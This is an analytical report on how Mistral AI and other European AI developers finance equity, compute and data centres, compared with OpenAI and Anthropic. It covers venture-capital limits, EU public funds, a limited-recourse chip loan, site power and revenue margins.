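OpenAI has raised about 26 times as much as Mistral, and Anthropic 37 times as much. OpenAI's total may include money that investors have promised but not yet paid. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank "committed" $110 billion to it in February, and such commitments often depend on later milestones.

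The American companies also gave up less ownership for the money they raised. Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation in the first quarter of 2026, according to Business Today's *AI startups now make up nearly half of US venture capital market* (2026), and $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation in May. The main block of shares in its flotation was 5.8% of the company, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). The extra shares and the private sale brought the total closer to 8%. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the company's value at around $1.5 trillion. Anthropic sold about 21% of itself in a year for $213 billion, while Mistral sold 27% in its last two rounds for €4.7 billion.

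OpenAI's autumn round shows that this supply of money has limits. The company wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as investors worried about the cost of AI infrastructure. It also postponed its stock market listing. Even so, the price was 47% higher than in March, and the smaller round still meant raising more in one payment than Mistral has raised in its history.

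The largest private American companies raised a record $150 billion in 2025, partly to build reserves against a downturn, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The biggest startups raised a record amount in 2025, dominated by AI* (2026). Mistral is much less able to withstand a downturn.

### Why large rounds are hard to fill in Europe

Europe attracts only about 5% of the world's venture capital, according to *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (Warso, 2026) reports that Europe's AI companies attracted about $17.5 billion of venture funding in 2025, up from a little over $10 billion the year before. But OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in 2025, more than twice the total for all European AI companies.

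One reason is that most EU countries pay pensions mainly out of current contributions, which leaves no large pool of savings to invest. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness put pension assets at 32% of GDP in the EU in 2022, compared with 100% in the United Kingdom and 142% in the United States. The pension funds that do exist put little into start-ups. ABP, the Dutch public-sector pension fund, is one of the more willing investors, and it plans to put about €1 billion into European venture capital over three years (Didymus, 2026, *ABP commits €250m to EQT-run Scaleup Europe Fund*), which is 0.2% of its roughly €500 billion in assets.

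Insurers have savings to invest, but the EU's Solvency II rules make unlisted shares expensive to hold. Under the standard formula, an insurer must have enough capital to survive a 49% fall in the value of its unlisted shares. The basic figure is 39% for listed shares in developed countries and 22% for holdings that qualify as long-term. Government bonds tie up much less of a life insurer's capital.

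Only about 18% of European venture capital crosses a national border, according to Clark Parsons of the European Startup Network, whom Batista Cabanas and Heinz interviewed in *AI power play*. Parsons says a founder in Paris or Stockholm has a good supply of local investors, while one in Lisbon or Bucharest may have to move. He cites Lovable, which has a Swedish founder, team and early investors but is registered in Delaware because American money is easier to reach from there.

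Few European funds are large enough to lead a round of this size. According to Batista Cabanas and Heinz, venture firms manage about $270 billion in the United States and $44 billion in Europe. Mistral's Series D alone equals 8% of the European total. Fund managers rarely put more than 10% to 15% of a fund into one company, so a fund would need €7 billion to €10 billion to comfortably invest €1 billion.

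But larger venture funds would not be enough to match the American rounds. American venture firms could not have filled OpenAI's $122 billion round in March 2026 by themselves, because it equals 45% of all the assets they manage. Most of the money came from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Anthropic's private share sale also drew on chip makers and cloud companies, which earn some of the money back when Anthropic buys their products. Europe has very few such companies. The obvious one is ASML, which supplied 76% of Mistral's Series C.

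The last difficulty for investors is selling their shares. A venture fund typically has about ten years to sell its holdings and repay its own investors, who can then put the proceeds into the next fund. The best prices are usually in New York, where the British chip designer Arm raised $4.87 billion in 2023 and the Swedish payments company Klarna raised $1.37 billion in 2025. Draghi's report found that close to 30% of the start-ups founded in Europe that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

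Exits are also difficult in America. Only 15 venture-backed companies went public there in the first quarter of 2026, according to a PitchBook count cited by Business Today. PitchBook warned that a few giant listings could absorb the money that smaller companies need. A European developer listing in New York would compete for the same investors.

Some of the causes go beyond the rules for funds. Luc Laeven, the European Central Bank's research director, argued in a blog post, which Koranyi covered for Reuters, that Europe has to move resources from cars, chemicals and steel into knowledge-based industries, and that this requires a shift towards venture capital and other equity. Factories and machinery make good security for loans, so an economy built on them could rely on banks in a way that AI developers can't.

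Europe does not lack capital. EQT, a Swedish investment firm, manages €269 billion, about as much as all American venture firms combined. Most of EQT's money is in buyouts, infrastructure and property, which are less risky than training a model that may be obsolete within a year. European savers may be right to avoid that risk. An investor who declined to back Aleph Alpha's general-purpose models, for instance, made a sound decision.

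### Who leads the largest rounds

If Europe could not fund its own AI developers, one would expect foreign investors to dominate the largest rounds, and for most of Mistral's history they did. American venture firms led the company's first three rounds. The pattern is similar but not uniform at other European developers. SoftBank of Japan led a $1.05 billion round for Wayve in 2024, while Prima Materia, the investment firm of Spotify co-founder Daniel Ek, led a €600 million round for Helsing in 2025.

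European money has played a leading part in Mistral's last two funding rounds, though it came from unusual sources. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* that manufacturers led both rounds. ASML can use Mistral's models in its own business, and Samsung makes memory and other chips for AI. Such investors can be more patient than venture funds, and they bring customers and contacts. Mensch said the Samsung deal "opens the door for further collaboration". But industrial companies invest to help their own business and may stop when their priorities change, so one large investment from ASML is weak evidence that a similar one will follow.

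American developers also commonly have foreign shareholders. SoftBank and a group of investors from the United Arab Emirates have joined OpenAI's latest round, and the Saudi company Humain put $3 billion into Elon Musk's xAI in February. This is not generally taken as a sign that America is short of capital. The investors in Mistral's Series D together bought about 14% of the company, so none of them came close to gaining control in that round.

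The European Commission is more worried about foreign dominance in large funding rounds. The European Innovation Council's *Scaleup Europe Fund* lists the risks as strategic dependency, relocation, foreign control and the loss of talent. Profits also go to foreign shareholders, and an American fund that profits from its stake in Mistral will probably invest most of the proceeds in America.

Warso is also concerned that investors can make their money conditional on changes to public policy. In 2025 a group of investors pledged €150 billion to European AI over five years, on condition that the EU simplify its rules. Warso suspects that much of this money would have come anyway, in which case Europe gave up some freedom to make its own laws in return for very little. The pledge is a good reason to examine what investors ask for, but it does little to justify singling out foreign investors, because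 the Swedish firm EQT was among those who made it.

Unlike their European counterparts, the American developers have most of their largest backers at home. If the Gulf investors pulled out, OpenAI would still have Amazon, Nvidia and the American funds. If Samsung and the American funds had not invested in Mistral in 2026, it is hard to name European investors who would have replaced them at the same price. Depending on foreign investors to fill the next round is a more serious problem than foreign ownership, which is a modest one while the stakes are small. Public funds are an attempt to reduce that dependence.

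### Public equity funds

The Scaleup Europe Fund is the only large EU vehicle designed to buy shares directly in companies of Mistral's size. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced it in September 2025. Its manager's lawyers, Debevoise (2026), say it was ready to invest by 5 August 2026. Its target is €5 billion, including €1 billion from the Commission. Didymus reports commitments of €250 million from ABP and €200 million from Denmark's state investment fund (*EIFO anchors EQT-managed European scaleup fund with €200m commitment*). The insurer Allianz, Novo Holdings, the Wallenberg family's investment companies and several Spanish and Italian institutions are also founding investors.

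EQT chooses the fund's investments on commercial grounds. The Commission has no say in these choices and invests on the same terms as the other investors. Companies can qualify if they are based in the EU or in certain countries associated with its research programme, or if they intend to move there. The fund covers technologies including AI, energy, space and biotechnology. It is meant to invest at least around €100 million in each company, including any later top-ups.

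The Scaleup Europe Fund's investments also have a ceiling of €300 million, according to *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico. The fund first invested in the Finnish satellite company ICEYE, then in Mistral in September. If the ceiling applied, the fund supplied at most 10% of the Mistral round, which it co-led. The Commission is providing a fifth of the fund's target, so the EU's own money would come to no more than about €60 million, or 2% of the round. Private companies and funds provided most of the Series D, though the fund's participation may have helped because a public backer can reassure other investors.

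The Commission hopes to expand the fund to €25 billion. It also has indirect schemes, such as a €3.75 billion programme launched in 2023 that invests in private growth funds, and those funds choose the companies.

In 2025 the British government set aside £500 million for its Sovereign AI Unit and chose James Wise, a partner at the venture firm Balderton, to chair the unit. The amount is less than a fifth of Mistral's Series D. It could matter a great deal to a start-up with 20 employees or a specialised developer with a small model, but it could not pay for a British rival to OpenAI.

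On 25 November 2026, the Commission proposed the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which would be large enough to lead rounds. The fund has a target of €50 billion and would make investments of more than €300 million, which existing EU funds can't. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in TelecomTV's *EC preps €50bn sovereign tech equity fund* that "we have to pool our resources in Europe" because critical technologies often need hundreds of millions of euros at a time. The EU would hold shares in the fund alongside member states and private investors.

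The fund has no budget yet. The proposed law would only empower the Commission to set it up, as CryptoPotato's *EU Targets €50B Fund for AI and Quantum* explains, and the Parliament and the member states have yet to consider the proposal. On 3 December the Commission was still working to establish the fund, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Much of the €50 billion would have to come from private investors. Citing the Financial Times, Standart's *Европа влиза в битката със САЩ и Китай* reports that officials hope to attract up to six private euros for every public euro. If the target includes that private money, the public contribution could be as little as €7 billion. In that case the fund would depend on the pension funds and insurers that have so far invested little.

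The eligibility rules are also vague. Asked which companies could apply, Virkkunen referred to public procurement that is open to "European Union-controlled entities" and to international partners. A strict version of that rule could penalise developers that took foreign investment because Europeans would not fund them. According to StartupCafe's *50 miliarde EUR pentru companii europene de AI și calcul cuantic*, a private firm would manage the fund. This might make its decisions less political, but the firm would be free to favour quantum computing or chips over AI models.

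Even at full size, the fund would hold less than half of what Anthropic raised in November alone, and its money would be split among several industries. The Commission wants the fund running by the start of 2028. A frontier training run would cost roughly three to four times as much by then as it does now, at the published growth rates. Mistral has never gone more than 15 months between equity rounds, so it will probably need to raise money again before the fund exists.

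## Paying for computing power

A developer that is short of equity can borrow to buy some of its chips instead of giving up more of the company, because a lender can seize and resell chips more easily than research. It can also rent chips from a cloud company or use a partner's. These options differ mainly in who loses money when chips stand idle or become obsolete.

### Renting, sharing and owning

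| Arrangement | Who buys the chips | Who loses if they fall in value | Who loses if they stand idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly rental | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Rental for several years | Cloud company | Developer during the contract, cloud company afterwards | Developer |
| Partner's compute | Partner or joint venture | Partner, or the venture's owners | Depends on the contract |
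| Ownership | Developer, often with lenders | Developer first, then lenders | Developer first, then lenders |

Mistral relied on compute rented from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and CoreWeave until 2026, according to Clubic's *Mistral obtient un financement de près d'un milliard d'euros*. A customer who rents by the hour can stop at any time, so the cloud company bears the risks and charges for them. But a developer that needs thousands of chips usually has to sign up for years and pay whether or not it uses them, which makes the contract much like a debt. Dario Amodei's warning about bankruptcy applies to such contracts. His example, in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"*, was a company that orders $1 trillion of compute and then has revenue of only $800 billion.

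Companies that rent computing power benefit most when prices fall. In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expected the industry to build too much and looked forward to leasing cheaper capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says there is an 'overbuild' of AI systems*. Prices had not fallen by March 2026. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel explained why an Nvidia H100 chip was worth more than three years earlier.

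Scarcity creates another problem for developers that rent computing power, because their supplier may be a competitor that wants the chips for itself. Google rents out computing power and also builds frontier models. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in Kantrowitz's *Google’s Frontier Imperative, Compute Scarcity Dilemmas, Future AI Products and Businesses* that the company's cloud business gives up short-term revenue to leave compute for those models.

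Partners can spare a developer the cost of buying chips, usually in return for shares, business or influence. In May 2025 Mistral, Nvidia, Bpifrance and the Emirati investment fund MGX announced a joint venture to build a 1.4-gigawatt campus in the Paris region (*MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI et NVIDIA annoncent la création d’une JV*, 2025). Clubic gives 2028 as the opening date. The owners of a joint venture share its losses, normally in proportion to their stakes. Mistral AI's *Mistral x HUMAIN* describes a similar partnership in Saudi Arabia, in which Humain contributes local infrastructure.

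Partners can also leave. In March 2025 the London cloud company Fluidstack and the French data-centre builder Eclairion announced a cluster for Mistral at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. It was to have about 18,000 chips and 40 megawatts of power, according to insideHPC's *Fluidstack and Eclairion to Deliver 18K GPU Supercomputer in France* (2025). A year later Fluidstack withdrew from the project. The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026) reports that it also dropped a €10 billion, one-gigawatt site in northern France because it had won larger contracts in the United States. Less than two weeks after that news, Mistral announced an $830 million loan to buy its own chips for Bruyères-le-Châtel.

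### How the $830 million loan works

Seven banks provided the loan: BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole, Natixis, HSBC, MUFG, Bpifrance and La Banque Postale. The last two belong to the French public sector, so the state carries some of the risk. According to Gide, Mistral's law firm, the loan consists of parts of about $720 million and €94 million and will help buy 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips.

Linklaters, which advised the banks, calls it the first "limited recourse" financing of AI chips in Europe. In a limited-recourse loan, the lenders rely mainly on the project's own assets and income, and have only a restricted claim on the borrower's other assets. The security is usually the equipment, the customer contracts and the project's bank accounts. Neither law firm gives this loan's security, interest rate or repayment period. The building can't be part of the security, because Eclairion owns the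 site and Mistral is a tenant, according to Data Center Map's *Eclairion Bruyères-le-Châtel*.

Repayment depends on several kinds of revenue. Nvidia will use some of the capacity, according to Gide. Other customers can rent chips through Mistral's cloud service, which took on its first outside users in March 2026, according to Mistral AI. Mistral uses the rest to serve its own models and train new ones. Training brings in no immediate revenue, so Mistral has to pay for those chips from other sales or from equity.

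Nvidia is therefore Mistral's supplier, shareholder and customer. Having Nvidia as a customer makes the loan safer, but it is weak evidence that anyone else wants to rent chips in France.

The loan comes to about $60,000 per chip, but it pays for only part of the project. If the banks lent three-quarters of the money, which would be normal for a project of this kind, the total would be $1.1 billion, or $80,000 per chip, including servers, networking and installation. Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt gives a similar $84,000 per chip, if each chip needs 2.2 kilowatts as in the original plan for the site. Epoch AI's figure, however, includes the building.

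The yearly cost depends on how long the chips stay useful. The table assumes five years, then four, and an 8% annual cost of capital.

| | Loan only | Assumed full cost |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $830 million | $1.1 billion |
| Per chip | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Per chip per year, five years, no interest | $12,000 | $16,000 |
| Per chip per year, five years, 8% | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Per chip per year, four years, 8% | $18,000 | $24,000 |

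Using a chip for four years instead of five would raise its yearly cost by a fifth. Idle time is even more expensive. At $20,000 a year, a chip costs $2.30 an hour if it runs constantly, but $4.60 per useful hour if it runs half the time.

Owning chips may not save much compared with renting them. Dwarkesh Patel puts the rent that OpenAI and Anthropic pay at $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt a year, or $22,000 to $29,000 a year for a chip that needs 2.2 kilowatts. Mistral's yearly $20,000 per chip rises to about $22,000 with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and Mistral still has to pay for the building and technicians. The financial case for owning is strongest if the chips keep earning money after Mistral has repaid the loan. Control over the chips may also matter more to Mistral than a small saving.

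If demand collapsed after two years, Mistral would still owe the banks about $208 million a year, assuming a five-year loan at 8%, and would have to find that money elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *Mistral AI borrows 830 million dollars to operate a new data center*, the company is unlikely to make a profit soon, so the money would probably come from equity. If Mistral stopped paying, the banks could take the chips and any contracts it had pledged.

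At that point the banks would be owed $536 million. If the chips lose 28% of their value each year, the rate Cottier and colleagues used, they would be worth about $570 million, just enough to repay the loan. But a fall in demand would hit other data centres too, and many would be selling chips at the same time. If resale prices halved, the banks would recover little more than half of what they were owed. Limited recourse would protect Mistral's other assets, but the company would struggle to train its next model after losing 13,800 chips.

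### Sweden and the plan for one gigawatt

In February 2026, Mistral announced a €1.2 billion investment in Sweden for its first data centre outside France, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral boss calls for European unity in AI race* (2026). The site is a former paper mill in Borlänge where the battery maker Northvolt had planned a factory. Mistral is building the data centre with the Swedish company EcoDataCenter, according to Dagens PS's *Rekord*, but how the two divide the cost isn't public.

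| Site | Power | Published financing | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, France | 44 MW | $830 million loan | Running by September 2026 |
| Les Ulis, France | 10 MW | None | Full operation due in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Borlänge, Sweden | 23 MW | €1.2 billion investment | Opening due in 2027 |

RTÉ's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres* gives the size of the Les Ulis site, which will run finished models rather than train new ones. The site may have opened late, since in September *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (Mealha, 2026) listed only one running facility, outside Paris, and one under construction in Sweden.

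Together the three sites have 77 MW. Mistral wants 200 MW by the end of 2027 and one gigawatt by 2030, as part of a €4 billion programme described in W.Media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering*. That budget is too small for the 2030 target. At the Swedish project's cost of about €52 million per MW, €4 billion would pay for 77 MW. At Epoch AI's average of roughly €33 million per MW, it would pay for about 120 MW. At these rates, a gigawatt would cost €33 billion to €52 billion, more than Mistral was worth in September 2026.

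To close this gap, Mistral plans to spend some of September's €3 billion in equity on data centres and is also seeking loans and advance orders. The European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender, is considering lending about €1 billion towards a €3 billion chip project in France and Sweden. The EIB's *TECH-EU MISTRAL AI GPU PROJECT FINANCING* (2026) listed the proposal as under appraisal in July, so the EIB had not yet committed any money. The bank's stated reasons for considering the loan are high upfront costs, uncertain demand and doubt about how long the chips will stay useful, the same risks that make private lenders cautious.

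Large customers can take on some of the demand risk. In August 2026 Mistral began selling "European Compute Units". *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (Mistral AI, 2026) describes them as commitments that customers later convert into access to Mistral's infrastructure. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports terms of around five years with no early exit. The customers bear the risk that Mistral builds late, and Mistral gets contracts it can show to a bank.

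The first five customers were ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. Stanciuc points out that an order from ASML, Mistral's largest investor in 2025, is weaker evidence about the open market than an order from an unconnected company would be. An order from a French state institution has the same weakness.

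In July 2026, Microsoft made a larger commitment, agreeing to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European infrastructure without taking a new stake in the company (Dastin, *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*). Mistral will install thousands of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, and Microsoft, from which Mistral previously rented computing power, will rent part of the capacity for its own cloud and AI services (Microsoft and Mistral, 2026). The deal reduces the risk that chips will sit idle, but Mistral can't train its models on the chips Microsoft uses. The companies have not published how they will divide the chips.

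### What "around 100%" meant

In Mealha's account, Arthur Mensch said after the September funding round that the compute Mistral owns was "going to grow around 100% in the next five years". Several outlets took this to mean that it would double. The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion in funding* and Gear Live's *Mistral Raised 3 Billion Euros, and Not Being American Was the Pitch* (2026) both state that owned capacity would "roughly double". Gear Live's article includes the target of one gigawatt by 2030 in the same paragraph.

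The doubling and the one-gigawatt figure can't both be right. Doubling the present capacity of 44 MW would give 88 MW by 2031, only slightly more than Mistral's three sites will provide once they are all running. One gigawatt would be about 23 times the present capacity.

Mensch more likely meant that Mistral would eventually own around 100% of the compute it uses. He gave the figure in a sentence that began by saying the long-term plan was "to fully rely on capacity that we are building ourselves". ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* and Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet* also print an ellipsis between "grow" and "around 100%". It could mark a pause or missing words, and the sentence makes sense if the missing word was "to".

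Growth of 100% *a year* would also roughly fit the targets, since 44 MW doubling every year would reach nearly 900 MW by the end of 2030. But nothing else in the sentence suggests a yearly rate. Mensch has not publicly clarified the remark, so it is a poor basis for forecasts. The megawatt targets are a better guide to his plans.

### How Europe's sites compare

Schwarz Group, the retailer that owns Lidl, is building the largest private project in Germany, a campus at Lübbenau, south-east of Berlin, at a cost of €11 billion to €13 billion. When Schwarz announced the project in November 2025, it said the campus would have an initial power connection of 200 MW and room for up to 100,000 AI chips, with the first phase due by the end of 2027. Schwarz also runs a cloud business and has large computing needs of its own, so it can fill some of the space without finding outside customers.

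| Site | Power | Chips | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Bruyères-le-Châtel | 44 MW | 13,800 GB300s, plus older chips | Running |
| Schwarz Group, Lübbenau | 200 MW at first | Up to 100,000 | First phase due by end of 2027 |
| MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia, Paris region | 1,400 MW | Not published | Opening due in 2028 |
| SpaceX, Colossus 2, United States | About 2,400 MW of long-term supply | 550,000 (Elon Musk's figure) | Partly running |

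SpaceX added about 210 MW at Colossus 2 in 91 days, according to SemiAnalysis estimates cited by Barrientos in *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Will Build More AI Computing Power*. That is nearly five times Mistral's present capacity. Power is only a rough measure of computing capacity, because newer chips do more computing per megawatt, but the difference is large. Barrientos also reports Musk's figure of 550,000 chips for two facilities in September 2026.

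China's sites are smaller than America's. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, had about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. That would equal about 38,000 of SpaceX's chips if Musk's count covers the same site. ITPro reports that Mensch told the Financial Times the new funding would give Mistral computing power "very comparable to what the Chinese labs have". This is more plausible than catching up with SpaceX, but a single Huawei site is a poor test of the claim because developers can rent capacity at many sites.

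The estimate that the EU hosts about 5% of the world's AI compute, which Kostanic takes from Epoch AI, is also based on where the compute is located. Researchers typically make such estimates by listing the large clusters they can find, multiplying the number of chips in each by their speed, and assigning the total to the country where the cluster is located. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that its database of AI supercomputers covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so the 5% figure is approximate. Including the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland would make Europe's share somewhat higher.

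A region's share of the world's AI chips, counted by location, is a poor guide to who uses them. Microsoft rents from the British company Nscale in Norway, Portugal and the United Kingdom, according to Sacra's *Nscale wins Microsoft sovereign AI deal*, and the Portuguese site would count towards the EU's share. Even Mistral's chips near Paris will partly serve Nvidia. Foreign companies want capacity in Europe because many customers there must keep their data within the region, and because nearby servers respond faster. American cloud providers support more than 80% of Europe's digital services, according to European Business Magazine's *Mistral Raises $830M for Nvidia-Powered AI Centres*. The compute available to European developers for training is therefore probably well below 5% of the world's total.

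New data centres in Europe won't necessarily give European developers more computing power. A company that signs a long lease on a data centre controls the chips inside it for years, wherever the building is. Governments that want more compute for European developers would have to reserve capacity for them, which is partly the purpose of the EU's planned AI gigafactories.

### Electricity, grid connections and chips

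Draghi's report on competitiveness found that EU companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. The handicap for AI developers is smaller than that gap suggests. Dwarkesh Patel, in his interview with Musk, *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*, put energy at only 10% to 15% of a data centre's total cost, with chips making up most of the rest. For one of Mistral's chips, doubling the electricity price from 10 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $2,000 a year to a cost of $22,000, or 9%. A developer could probably absorb that, but a cloud company competing on price might not. OpenAI paused its Stargate data-centre project in the United Kingdom over energy costs and regulation, according to *AI Funding Pulse*, an online news digest.

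Electricity prices vary widely within Europe. France has a large nuclear fleet and northern Sweden has plentiful hydropower, which helps explain why Mistral builds data centres in both countries.

Getting enough electricity is harder than paying for it. The International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI* found that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and that waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. A chip may be obsolete before its data centre is connected to the grid. Developers can reduce the delay by choosing old industrial sites, such as paper mills, that already have strong grid connections. The joint venture near Paris has recruited the electricity company EDF and the French grid operator RTE as partners.

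SpaceX instead brought in its own power stations. SemiAnalysis counted 89 gas turbines at Colossus 2 that can generate about 2.5 gigawatts, but emissions limits restrict them to about 1.24 gigawatts in the long term. A planned grid connection would add 1.2 gigawatts, still leaving the site about 300 megawatts short of what it needs. Draghi's report put EU gas prices at four to five times American levels, so this method would be expensive for European developers.

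The supply of chips is the other limit. Demand for compute still exceeded supply in the autumn of 2026, according to the SemiAnalysis researchers in Kantrowitz's *Can AI Keep Growing Exponentially?*. A new buyer has to compete for production with companies that ordered years ahead and in much larger quantities. The Decoder reported in early 2026 that Anthropic planned to invest in at least ten gigawatts of computing capacity over several years, ten times Mistral's target for 2030. If a European fund suddenly doubled every developer's budget, it might mostly raise the price of the chips already available.

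Dylan Patel expects the supply of ASML's chip-making machines to be the main constraint on computing power by 2030. ASML is a Mistral shareholder, but it sells its machines to chip manufacturers and has no AI chips to offer Mistral. Nvidia, also a shareholder, does have AI chips, but it has to follow American export rules, which already restrict the chips it can sell to China. If the US government restricted sales to Europe, Mistral could keep using the chips it owned but would have trouble getting new ones for the next generation.

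## Customers and revenue

Banks lend against Mistral's chips because they expect customers to pay to use them. Equity investors can wait longer for a return, but they are also counting on later sales. When each generation of models costs more than the last, revenue eventually has to cover the cost because investors can't keep doing so.

How much of its revenue a developer can spend on research, salespeople and everything else depends on its gross margin, the share of sales left after paying for inference and the other costs of serving customers. On sales of €1 billion, a 20% margin leaves €200 million, while an 80% margin leaves €800 million.

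Anthropic's gross margin was minus 94% in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025), meaning that it spent $1.94 on serving customers for every dollar they paid. In the first half of 2026, it kept 85 cents of each dollar after those costs, by Tom's Hardware's calculation. Marketing and fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude took 19 of those cents. The remaining 66 cents added up to almost $11 billion, which covered the compute for training and research but not quite all the salaries and other costs. The margin may also make the business look slightly more profitable than it is, because Anthropic was short of chips and could not serve everyone who wanted to buy.

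### What Mistral sells

In February 2026, Mensch said Mistral's annualised revenue was more than $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*. The figure is the previous month's sales multiplied by 12, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*.

In January, Mensch was aiming for more than €1 billion in revenue in 2026, according to Journal de l'Économie's *Mistral AI vise le milliard d’euros de chiffre d’affaires en 2026* (2026). In February, his target was $1 billion of annual recurring revenue by the end of the year. In September, he expected to pass that level but gave no new figure, according to The Paypers.

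If Mistral's monthly sales rose steadily from $33 million in January to $83 million in December, it would end the year at an annual rate of $1 billion, but its sales for the year would total only about $650 million to $700 million.

Mensch described Mistral's business under oath on 12 May 2026, before a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), Mistral charges customers of its hosted models by the token, a small unit of text or other data. One model costs €1 per million tokens read and €3 per million written. Other customers run the software on their own machines and pay for a licence and for Mistral's engineers to adapt it to their business. Mistral also rents out computing power.

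Mistral doesn't publish how its revenue divides between licences, engineers' time and chip rental, but their margins probably differ a lot. Licences cost Mistral little because the customer pays for the chips. Engineers are expensive, and Mistral has to repay loans on the chips it rents out. Mensch told the inquiry that margins on ordinary cloud services, such as hosting and databases, are too low to build a company on. He wants to start with AI and add those services later.

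In September, Mistral AI had more than 125 large companies as customers, by its own count, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC. If all of the $1 billion came from them, they would pay an average of $8 million each, so losing a few would noticeably reduce revenue. Anthropic has nearly 12,000 customers that spend at least $100,000 a year, including about 250 that spend $10 million or more, according to Hindustan Times.

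About 75% of Mistral's sales were in Europe in May, including 30% in France. Public bodies bought about 20% of its software, and French ones accounted for half of that. Mensch gave the public-sector shares from memory.

### The American comparison

| Developer | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17 billion | $68 billion (the quarter multiplied by four) |
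| OpenAI | $10 billion | $50 billion (end of November) |
| Mistral AI | Not published | More than $400 million (February); target of more than $1 billion by the end of 2026 |

The quarterly figures come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have counted revenue differently. Even if Mistral reaches its target, OpenAI will have about 50 times its revenue, a gap too wide for any accounting difference to explain. OpenAI has also raised about 26 times as much capital as Mistral.

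Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has shown that its sales can pay for new generations of models indefinitely. OpenAI's revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 covered only 38% of its costs, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, but its operating margin fell to minus 3% in the third. It owes suppliers $70.7 billion under existing commitments in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is slightly more than its annualised revenue. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that Anthropic will need annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its committed spending.

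Sales can also stall after one weak model. OpenAI's sales rose sharply when it released GPT-6 in September, but its annualised revenue then stayed flat for two months, largely because of GPT-6.2's weak debut. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that annualised revenue in November was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. OpenAI could afford the setback because it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, whereas Mistral has no comparable reserve.

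### How much training €1 billion pays for

At the May hearing, Mensch estimated that one gigawatt of capacity costs $50 billion over five years, or $10 billion a year, and can bring in about $20 billion a year. That gives a gross margin of about 50%. He was describing a well-run company with about a gigawatt, more than 20 times Mistral's current capacity, so Mistral's margin could be lower.

The table applies his 50% and Anthropic's 85% to €1 billion of revenue. It assumes that marketing and resellers take 19% of revenue, as they did at Anthropic, and that research staff take 40% of the research budget, near the middle of the range Cottier and colleagues found. It also assumes that the final training run uses 12% of research compute, roughly its share at Z.ai.

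| € million | 50% margin | 85% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Serving customers | −500 | −150 |
| Marketing and resellers | −190 | −190 |
| **Left for research** | **310** | **660** |
| Research staff | −124 | −264 |
| **Research compute** | **186** | **396** |
| Final training run | 22 | 48 |

A final run of €22 million is within the likely range for Mistral Large 4. A developer with €1 billion of revenue could therefore probably keep training models of that size without new investors, as long as its administrative costs, which the table leaves out, were low.

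€310 million could not pay for training frontier models. OpenAI's research and development expense in 2025 was about €16 billion, the closest figure to the cost of one generation of frontier models. At the rate Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, its training and research would use up €310 million in about 11 days.

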